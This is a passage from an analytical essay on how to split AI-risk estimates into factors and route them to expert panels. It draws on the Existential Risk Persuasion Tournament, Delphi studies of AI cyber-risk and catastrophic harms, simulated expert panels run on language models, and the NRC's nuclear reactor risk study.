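| If growth has exceeded 15% in a year by 2070 | 3% | 1% |

Dividing the first row by the second gives each group's implied probability of AGI by 2070, which is 33% for the specialists and 22.5% for the superforecasters. This assumes that AI can cause extinction only if AGI exists by then, and that almost all the extinction risk in such a world comes from AI. The specialists' first-row estimate is nine times the superforecasters'. Disagreement about whether AGI arrives accounts for a factor of 1.5, and disagreement about what happens afterwards accounts for a factor of 6.

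If the AI specialists supply only the first factor, the estimate is 0.33 × 1%, or 0.33%, which is not far above the superforecasters' own 0.225%. If they supply only the second, it is 0.225 × 6%, or 1.35%. As with Carlsmith's premises, the choice of panel matters least for the machine-learning question, which is the easiest to assign.

These figures are rough, because dividing one median by another doesn't necessarily give the median of the individual ratios. The implied probabilities of AGI also look low compared with the answers to another question. The organisers asked when the first advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, would arrive. The median specialist said 2046 and the median superforecaster said 2060. But the two groups were still closer on when AI would arrive than on its consequences.

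The AI specialists and the superforecasters seem to disagree mainly about danger when the question is split at AGI, but mainly about economics when it is split at explosive growth. The specialists gave a 25% chance of a year with growth above 15% before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. That is about a tenfold gap, while their estimates of extinction after such growth differ only by a factor of three. An organiser who splits the question at explosive growth should therefore send the growth question to economists, but the tournament had no panel of economists.

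The growth chain would also leave out most of the risk. For the AI specialists, it gives 25% × 3% = 0.75%, well under half of their unconditional estimate of 2%. They must think AI could cause extinction without a year of explosive growth first.

### The questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, covering AI progress, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters were about as accurate as specialists answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that chance could easily explain.

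AI was an exception. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened, as reported in the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

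| What happened | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Leading AI models now solve nearly every problem in MATH, and developers compare them on tests harder than MATH and MMLU.

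An organiser could turn the table into performance weights. One standard rule starts everyone with equal weight and multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to what happened. If the four questions were independent, the rule would give the AI specialists 65 times the superforecasters' weight. But all four outcomes reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. If the four count as one typical question, the ratio is about 3. With so little evidence, a ratio nearer 3 than 65 seems right to me, and it would apply only to questions about AI capabilities.

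The climate technology forecasts are a reason not to read too much into this. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the climate specialists' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. Specialists may simply be optimistic about the technology they work on, and four AI questions are not enough to tell whether their accuracy came from that optimism or from knowledge.

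Superforecasters don't always expect slower AI progress either. In a survey published in February 2026, the institute asked its LEAP panel when AI would beat superforecasters' accuracy on a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. Because the question was about forecasting, the superforecasters were arguably the specialists. Many participants added that an early AI win would mean little, because the benchmark includes many questions about weather, sport and financial data, where AI can easily get the relevant numbers.

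Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over a typical individual, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. For short-term factors, an organiser might do better to recruit more people and give them a trend line to start from than to focus on their credentials.

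None of this shows whose view of catastrophe to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will come in to show they were wrong. A more charitable explanation is that the start of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line, as Karger pointed out in the interview, so people who expect very different futures can still agree about the next two years.

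### Looking for the cause of the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and asked them to find out why. It published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned group had eleven specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. Effective altruists try to do the most good with limited resources, and many of them work on AI risk. The organisers chose participants for their disagreement, so the concerned group's estimates don't represent AI specialists in general.

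Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

The two groups nearly agreed on whether powerful AI will exist by 2100, so that doesn't explain their disagreement about risk either. The organisers defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks. The sceptics gave it a 90% chance of existing by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 88%. If catastrophe requires such AI, the sceptics' estimates imply a risk of about 0.13% once it exists, and the concerned group's imply 23%. Swapping the two groups' answers on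 powerful AI would leave their overall risk estimates almost unchanged.

The groups may still have pictured different systems. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do great harm, and that people would still be needed for many uncommon tasks. A growth forecast would have the same problem if economists imagined a mild version of rapid AI progress.

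Participants also looked for cruxes, or questions with answers by 2030 that would change people's estimates of the risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would on average close about 1.2 points, or 5%, of a 22.7-point gap between their estimates.

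The arithmetic of conditional probability explains why the sceptics expected to move so little. According to Karger, they gave the METR finding about a 1% chance, and it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. If x is their estimate without the finding, weighting the two cases by their probabilities must give back the current 0.1%:

0.1% = (0.01 × 1%) + (0.99 × x)

This gives x ≈ 0.09%. The finding would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold, but their estimate hardly falls if the finding never comes, because they don't expect it to.

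The institute identified four main sources of disagreement about the risk by 2100:

- how long it will take for AI to far exceed people in every relevant field;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction;
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

An organiser could send the first two to machine-learning specialists, the third to people who study weapons and disease, and the fourth to political scientists. Economists would have less to do, because the near-term economic effects of AI, which people often discuss in this debate, were not strong cruxes for either group.

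Some of the disagreement falls outside any specialist field. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted as a way to forecast. Knowing more about machine learning wouldn't settle which starting point is right.

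The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer timescale. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. A factor defined as catastrophe "by 2100" therefore reflects views about timing as well as danger. Asking each panel for estimates for more than one date would help separate the two.

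### Why nobody has a track record on catastrophe

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, but the forecasts for 2100 will stay open for decades, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for long-term questions. Participants predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned more for closer predictions. Karger and his collaborators had tested the method on short-term questions with 1,500 members of the public. People who predicted superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive.

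Weighting the tournament's participants by their reciprocal scores would nearly erase the difference between the groups. The best-scoring fifth of AI specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI specialists and 0.38% for superforecasters. But that fifth was only five people. Superforecasters also earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters well, and were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another a lot. A good reciprocal score may therefore show that someone knows what their colleagues think rather than that they know the risk.

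Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long record of ordinary forecasts can't show who is good at estimating rare events. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and on those questions the better forecaster gains very little. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, it would take around a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead.

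That number depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the noise cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough under the same assumptions. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Karger described similar research, in which people estimate small risks with known frequencies, such as death from lightning or a bee sting. An organiser could use such questions to test who estimates small probabilities well, but the test wouldn't show whether that skill carries over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it does, because nothing like an AI catastrophe has happened before.

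Estimates of small probabilities are also very sensitive to the question's format. Members of the public had put extinction from AI at 2%. When the organisers showed them a list of known low probabilities, their median fell to 1 in 30 million, a drop by a factor of 600,000. Some were probably just choosing the lowest number listed, because several did so again when a later version left out the smallest examples. Nobody had tried this on the specialists or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview. Their estimates may be much less sensitive to format, but the eightfold gap between the two groups is tiny compared with the list's effect on the public. An organiser who sends factors to separate panels should at least use the same response format for every panel.

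### Whether worried people choose the field

The specialists' higher estimates may reflect who becomes a specialist. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and that their colleagues then reinforce the belief. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably fear it will do great harm. Narayanan and Kapoor see a stronger version of this among people who work on AI safety, where a high estimate of doom can signal commitment to the cause. The tournament's experts did have ties to one community. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

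Karger replied that selection worked in both directions. The most worried experts may have stayed away because they preferred to work on reducing the risks. Three superforecasters told him that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger, so the superforecasters who did take part may have been more worried than most. He also noted that the experts' estimates were close to those in earlier surveys, but this is only modest reassurance because those surveys could have had the same bias. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters as a group lean towards worry too, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism.

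Prior concern also doesn't show that an estimate is wrong. A person may study AI risk because they are worried, or become worried by studying it, and a one-time survey can't show which came first. Selection bias should matter less for forecasts of capabilities than for forecasts of catastrophe. If people enter the field because they expect AI to become powerful, their forecasts of AI progress should be too high, but their forecasts for the four resolved benchmarks were too low.

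An organiser could ask specialists what they thought of the risk before they entered the field and check whether those early views predict their current ones. It would also help to include AI researchers who don't work on safety and report their answers separately.

### Choosing the weights

The best argument for giving specialists more weight is that AI is changing quickly. Karger said that superforecasters proved themselves on ordinary geopolitical questions, and that predicting the direction of a fast-moving field may require people at its frontier. The four AI benchmarks support this for capabilities but provide little evidence about the later factors, where the specialists' advantage would have to come from knowledge of politics, weapons or institutions that most of them don't have.

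Superforecasters have a measured record of accuracy, and their training is supposed to reduce common biases. Narayanan and Kapoor think that anyone who relies on these estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters', because past research found that specialists forecast less well. In the tournament, however, specialists were just as accurate as superforecasters on questions in their own fields, which weakens that argument. Superforecasters also gave much lower estimates for Carlsmith's later premises than his reviewers did, and nobody has a record of resolved questions on those premises.

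Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should trust neither group. In their view, a probability can persuade a sceptic only if it rests on past cases, a reliable theory or the forecaster's record. An AI catastrophe has no past cases and no theory comparable to the physics of asteroid impacts, and a record of ordinary forecasts doesn't show how well someone can forecast a catastrophe. They also think the logarithmic score encourages inflated estimates, because the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens is unlimited. A forecaster who is unsure between several values does best by reporting their average, which a few high values can raise well above the median. But the average is the right figure for a decision about a single event, as the MTAIR model showed, so this incentive isn't a bias in itself.

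Their objection doesn't apply equally to every factor. They accept forecasts of AI milestones such as benchmark results and economic effects, because these events are common enough for a forecaster to build a record. But they warn that an AI's high exam scores don't even show whether it can replace workers. An organiser who agreed with them could still send the capability and adoption factors to specialists and weight their answers by how well they did on test questions. The product of those answers would not be a probability of catastrophe, because the organiser would have to describe the last factor in words.

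A government can't avoid that factor altogether, because deciding not to restrict AI also depends on some view of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit people's freedom, and that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Someone who finds the specialists' 12% plausible could equally ask for policies that help if the risk is high.

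Karger advises running the decision with both groups' numbers. Sometimes the choice of group makes no difference. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the various risks, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI. In other cases the choice changes the decision. If a safety rule is justified only when the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is above 5%, it is justified under the specialists' estimate of 12% but not under the superforecasters' 2.13%. In a linear pool, the combined estimate exceeds 5% when the specialists get more than 29% of the weight. An organiser who can't defend a precise weight may still be able to judge whether the specialists should get more or less than that.

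## A cyber-risk panel that answers every question and a Delphi study whose experts choose theirs

Two recent studies of AI risk made opposite decisions about which questions each expert should answer. In December 2025, researchers led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and nine cybersecurity experts estimated every factor in one of the models. In June 2026, another team published 272 experts' ratings of 24 risks from AI. Each expert rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about. Both teams used a form of Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which people see the group's anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own.

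### One ransomware scenario in ten factors

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model estimates the expected damage in dollars per year:

annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

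The probability of success is itself split into steps, which come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' aims under 14 headings, such as "initial access" and "lateral movement". An attack succeeds only if every step does. The experts estimate each step's probability assuming the previous step succeeded, so their estimates can be multiplied.

Human experts worked through only one of the nine scenarios, in which attackers in the middle of a five-level scale of capability carry out ransomware attacks on small firms. Cybersecurity experts were asked about all ten of its factors. Seven are steps of the attack, which are technical questions. The other three are the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes and the size of the ransom. These are closer to economics, because they depend largely on how much crime pays and how likely the police are to intervene.

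The team first used past incidents and industry reports to estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, then had a specialist review the estimates. In the paper on their method, Murray and colleagues describe testing this kind of review by giving one reviewer twelve probabilities. They had falsified three of the probabilities and the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and planted errors are probably easier to spot than real mistakes.

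Murray and colleagues then used two benchmarks to link each factor to AI capability. Cybench contains 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and they generally used it for factors that involve cryptography or creative use of tools. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them, and they used it for factors that depend on how real systems work. They picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. Experts made 50 estimates, five for each of the ten factors. Each of the five assumed that a different task was the hardest one the attackers' AI could reliably solve.

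This design assumes a given level of AI capability, so nobody has to forecast when AI will reach it. But the experts still have to judge what else an AI can do if it can solve a certain task, which is a machine-learning question. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought benchmarks were most useful for showing whether a capability exists, and much less useful for showing how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Neither of the two benchmarks covers social engineering, in which attackers deceive people.

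### Nine experts and two rounds

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each estimate, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the truth lay between those two, and their reasons. With 50 estimates, each expert gave 200 numbers per round. To reduce the work, the team left out any factor that already had a probability of at least 85% without AI, since AI could not raise it much.

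The experts first made their estimates alone, then met online to discuss them. Superforecasters ran the discussion and questioned the experts' reasons. Each expert then gave a second and final set of answers alone. One model of this kind can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

Some answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the value without AI, apparently without noticing that value. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI capability. Routing five factors to each of two panels would at least reduce the load, to 25 estimates per person.

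### Why one panel answered everything

Murray and colleagues kept the same group throughout because estimating one factor helps people estimate the others. For example, an expert who has just estimated how often attacks succeed can better judge how many criminals will attempt them.

They also wanted people who knew both AI and cybersecurity. The workshop participants described a shortage of such people. The shortage is probably worse in biology, which Murray and colleagues think overlaps less with AI than cybersecurity does. Dividing nine experts into two panels would have left four or five in each.

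However, the shortage comes partly from using one panel. Someone who negotiates with ransomware gangs for an insurer could say what small firms pay without knowing much about AI. If the organisers had sent that factor to a separate panel, they could have recruited from a much larger group.

The team's pooling method gives a stronger reason for using a single panel. In each of many simulation runs, a computer picks one of the nine experts at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Each expert is equally likely to be picked, so the weights are equal, and each simulated total reflects one person's view of the whole scenario. This method multiplies each expert's values before pooling across experts, which is impossible when the factors are routed to different specialists.

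Suppose one expert thinks AI will double the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success, while another expects no change in any of them. The first expects total damage to rise eightfold and the second expects it to stay the same, so their average estimate is 4.5 times the current damage. Averaging their answers to each factor before multiplying gives 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 times. If an organiser sent one factor to the first expert and the other two to the second, the estimate would be 2 times the current damage, or 4 times if the first expert received two factors and the second received one.

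This method keeps the links between one person's answers, but it doesn't model how the factors affect each other. Murray and colleagues point out that more criminals will probably attempt an attack if it is more likely to succeed. If AI doubles the probability of success and this attracts twice as many attackers, damage quadruples. An expert who answers both questions can allow for this informally. A separate panel estimating the number of attackers could do so only if someone told it the new probability of success.

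### Narrow questions or one broad question

An organiser could instead describe an AI system to the same experts and ask them directly how much damage it would cause in a year. People who have used a system know things about it that its benchmark scores don't show. A direct answer can also include effects that are missed when the separate estimates are multiplied, such as many new attackers joining in once a type of attack becomes profitable. On this view, splitting the estimate helps experts explain their answer, but multiplying the parts doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

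Murray and colleagues accept some of this. They note that experts can often judge a broad outcome from experience, while a list of specific steps will always miss some of the ways it could happen. They also warn that experts who answer narrow questions may each imagine a different attack, so that their combined answers don't describe any attack that could occur. Routing would make this worse, because no expert would have to make their assumptions about one factor consistent with their assumptions about the next.

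They argue for splitting broad questions into narrow factors because people answer less accurately when they have to weigh many considerations at once. Narrow factors are also easier to match with benchmarks, which usually measure narrow skills, and defenders can use them to see which steps stop most attacks. As a compromise, they keep splitting a step until an expert can estimate each part, but leave it whole if there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

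The experiments by MacGregor and Armstrong give each side some support. Splitting helped with very large numbers, and the annual damage from ransomware is probably one of them. But the number of attackers may be no easier to estimate than the damage they do. A simple test would be to ask the same panel for total damage before showing them the factors, and later compare that estimate and the one calculated from the factors with data on real attacks.

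### What the panel's answers showed

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the assumed AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues note that this may be because a probability can't exceed 1, while a quantity has no upper limit. But the quantities are also the factors furthest from the panel's technical expertise. If the organisers could add one more panel, people who study criminal markets would be a sensible choice.

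More than three quarters of the simulated increases in total damage were smaller than the mean increase. As with Carlsmith's reviewers, a few high values raised the average far above the typical one.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and how far their best guesses were from the group's mean. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts gave narrow ranges even when they were far from everyone else, and Hill's proposal to give more weight to firmly held judgements would favour those answers. Nobody knows the true values, so those answers may be right.

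Language models supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios. The results for all nine suggest that the best AI of October 2025 would raise expected damage in seven, and that an AI able to solve every task in both benchmarks would raise it further. In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large firms, expected damage fell. That is partly an artefact, because the language models gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the very high values that had raised the average. The results for the October 2025 AI are out of date, because AI systems have since become much better at cyber tasks.

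The team also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change in damage, using logarithms because damage is the product of the factors. If the number of attackers triples and the probability of success doubles, damage rises sixfold, and the number of attackers accounts for log 3 / log 6, or 61%, of the increase. No single factor dominated across the nine scenarios, so these results give no reason to focus the search for specialists on one or two factors, whereas two premises in Carlsmith's chain clearly deserved most of that effort. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

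### Language models in place of scarce experts

To produce the estimates for those eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, play five different cybersecurity experts. They tested this method on the scenario that the human panel had worked through. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps grow when the quantities are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success were each half the human figure, total damage would be an eighth of the human estimate. The two estimates of the increase in total damage sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

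The model also sometimes gave a lower figure for a harder task than for an easier one. This is inconsistent with the instructions, since an AI that can solve the harder task can also solve the easier one.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) went further and used language models for the whole procedure, including the mediator that summarises the answers between rounds. (Fritz also worked on the cyber-risk models.) In their main accuracy test, they hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel of five simulated experts to predict it from the other systems' scores. The table gives results for panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and compares their errors with those from averaging the other systems' scores.

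| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores: GPT-5.1 | Correlation with true scores: Opus 4.1 | Average error: GPT-5.1 | Average error: Opus 4.1 | Average error: simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 | 0.95 | 5.7 points | 6.1 points | 12.3 points |
| Cybench | 0.97 | 0.98 | 4.5 points | 4.9 points | 20.0 points |
| CyberGym | 0.91 | 0.93 | 5.6 points | 4.9 points | 16.7 points |

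When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, the correlations on Cybench and CyberGym became negative. The panels' accuracy therefore came mainly from information about how good the various AI systems are. This is good evidence for using language models to estimate factors about AI capability, but weak evidence of how well they can estimate the number of criminals or the size of ransoms.

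Lorenz and Fritz also compared the simulated panels with two human panels from an earlier study by Murray's group. The human panels had estimated the probability of success at one step of an attack, given AI of various capabilities. Their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from one of the human panels by 5 points and Opus 4.1 by about 13. Agreement with that panel is a weak test, however, because the other human panel agreed with it less than either model did.

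For the ransomware scenario, the simulated panels did badly on one factor, the amount paid by victims who pay the ransom. The instructions gave a baseline without AI in which 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts on each panel started instead from $165,000, the average over all victims (30% of $550,000). This resembles the economist's mistake with the adoption question. Lorenz and Fritz found the error by reading the models' reasoning. When they reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. Repeating a question with a human panel would have been far slower and more expensive.

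Giving the models different specialist roles made little difference to their estimates. In the first round, simulated experts with different roles but the same underlying language model differed by 2.4 points on average, while those with the same role but different models differed by 4.8. After the experts had seen the group's feedback, these gaps were 0.5 and 4.4. Replacing all five security specialists with identical "superforecasters" changed the estimates for the earlier study by only two or three points. So telling a language model that it is an economist probably won't give it much economic knowledge that it wasn't already using. An organiser who wants a range of views would do better to use several models.

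The simulated experts also estimated their own uncertainty poorly. Their ranges contained the true benchmark score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Their estimates differed most from people's, and from each other's, on questions far from existing data. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a well-known survey of experts on melting ice sheets, both models' median forecasts of sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming were about half the human experts' median. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Newer models may do better, but the probability of an AI catastrophe is at least as far from existing data as the sea level in 2300.

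### Letting experts choose their risks

The 272-expert study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with the shortage of all-round experts by letting people skip questions. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. They came from 37 countries, although 79% were from Europe or North America. Between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

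The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Between rounds, participants saw other people's anonymous reasons and charts of the group's answers. The organisers pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective measures against the risks. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity.

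| Risk | Business as usual | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm. With practical measures, only five were above 10%, but all 24 were at 5% or more. These figures are much higher than those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, largely because the threshold for catastrophe is much lower. A loss of $100 billion counts here, while the tournament required the death of more than 10% of humanity.

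The published figures are plain averages in which everyone who rated a risk counts equally. But letting people choose which risks to rate also weights their answers by self-rated expertise, because someone who claims to know a risk gets full weight on it and everyone else gets none.

The ranking of risks is harder to interpret because different people rated different risks. If the most pessimistic participants tend to study dangerous capabilities, that risk will rank higher than it would if the same people had rated every risk. The ranking is also uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) overlaps with the one for false information (8.9% to 18.1%).

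For one question, all participants, whatever their expertise, chose the three risks from the full list that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of participants, and concentration of power came second. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but twentieth by severity. People may worry more about certain risks when they know less about them, or the severity scale may miss something they care about, so the comparison can't show which group has the better judgement.

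### Why these answers can't be multiplied or added

The study splits AI risk by kind of harm, not by causal step, so each answer covers the whole causal chain for its risk. A labour economist who gives a probability of catastrophic unemployment has to estimate what AI will be able to do, how quickly firms will adopt it and how many people will lose their jobs. Multiplying the answers for two independent risks would give the probability that both catastrophes happen, not the probability of a longer chain.

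Adding the answers doesn't give the total risk either. Taking 10% for 18 of the risks and 5% for the other six, the sum is 210%, which is impossible for a probability. Even if all 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − (0.90¹⁸ × 0.95⁶) ≈ 0.89

or 89%. But the risks aren't independent, and some of them overlap. The study itself gives the example of an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, which could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. If developers had released that AI too early because of a race with their rivals, the same disaster could also count under competition.

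If all the answers described the same few disasters, the total could be as low as the largest single answer, 21.5%. The published averages are therefore consistent with any total from 21.5% to 100%. The study did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and it warns readers not to infer that this probability is high. To get a total from ratings like these, an organiser would have to define the risks so that each disaster belongs to exactly one of them, or ask for the total separately.

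The severity scale could also lead two experts who expect exactly the same events to give different answers. The organisers admit that its levels may not match across kinds of harm, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be as bad as 100 million deaths rather than one million. The scale also has a gap, because a $50 billion loss is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

### Whether people know what they know

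The experts' choice of risks in the Delphi study and the ranges in the cyber-risk study both depend on how well people judge their own knowledge. Burgman and colleagues' workshops are still the most direct test of this, and neither self-ratings nor status reliably predicted accuracy in them. Later evidence from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament concerns people's fields rather than their self-ratings, but it also suggests that specialists have only a modest advantage.

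The 272-expert study acknowledges that its participants may be less calibrated than forecasters with a track record. Its organisers chose specialists because they thought generalists wouldn't know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart. They also acknowledge that people may be especially worried about the risks they know best. The tournament faced the same problem of selection by prior concern.

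Only 34 of the 272 participants chose to rate the risk with the fewest ratings. Averaging 34 answers already reduces random error a great deal, but it can't remove an error that all 34 people share. An organiser could check for a shared error by asking a random sample of the other participants to rate the risk too. If their answers were much lower, that would show that the choice of panel affects the result, but not which group is right. Test questions about each risk, such as how many AI-related fraud cases will be reported in the following year, could help to settle that.

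## Nuclear reactor risk, with a separate panel for each technical issue

In the late 1980s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assigned questions to fields in advance, which nobody did in either of those studies. It was estimating the risk of severe accidents at five American nuclear power plants. It picked 28 technical questions that existing data couldn't settle and divided them among seven panels of specialists. The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150, 1990) sets out the procedure and the results.

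### The chain from a fault to its victims

A severe accident is one that damages the reactor's core. The NRC's analysts divided every such accident into five stages.

1. An initiating event, such as the loss of outside electricity, starts the accident.
2. Safety systems fail and the core begins to overheat. The analysts sorted the possible conditions of the plant at this point into about 20 "plant damage states".
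3. The core melts. The steel vessel around it, and the containment building around the vessel, either hold or fail. This stage has between a few hundred and a few thousand versions, depending on the plant.
4. Radioactive material escapes. The analysts sorted the possible releases into about 50 groups.
5. The release harms people nearby.

The risk is then a sum over every path through these stages:

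risk = sum of [frequency of the initiating event × P(damage state given the event) × P(progression given the damage state) × P(release given the progression) × average harm from the release]

The NRC added up the probabilities of thousands of paths, calculating each as a chain of conditional probabilities, as Carlsmith did for a single path. The sum leaves out some paths, including sabotage. The NRC advises caution with any estimated risk below one in ten million per year of operation, because events outside the model could matter more.

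Each probability here is also conditional only on the stage just before it, whereas the general rule conditions on everything that has happened so far. The shortcut works if the description of each stage includes every detail that affects the later ones. For example, if the specialists on melting cores need to know whether the water sprays are working, the plant damage state has to include that information. Much of the work of joining the separate panels went into these descriptions.

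### Which questions went to which panel

The analysts chose questions that were highly uncertain, were likely to matter to the final risk, and lacked widely accepted data. They drew up a first list from an earlier draft of the study, and the panels could add or drop items. The table shows how the NRC divided the 28 questions, which it called issues.

| Panel | Issues | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Accident frequency | 5 | How often do certain valves fail? |
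| Pump seals | 1 | How often do the seals of the coolant pumps leak, and how badly? |
| Events inside the vessel | 4 | How much hydrogen does the melting core produce? |
| Loads on the containment building | 3 | How far does the pressure rise when the vessel breaks? |
| Molten core and containment | 2 | Does the molten core melt through the building's steel shell? |
| Strength of the containment building | 5 | At what pressure does the building fail? |
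| Radioactive releases | 8 | How much material escapes from the vessel? |

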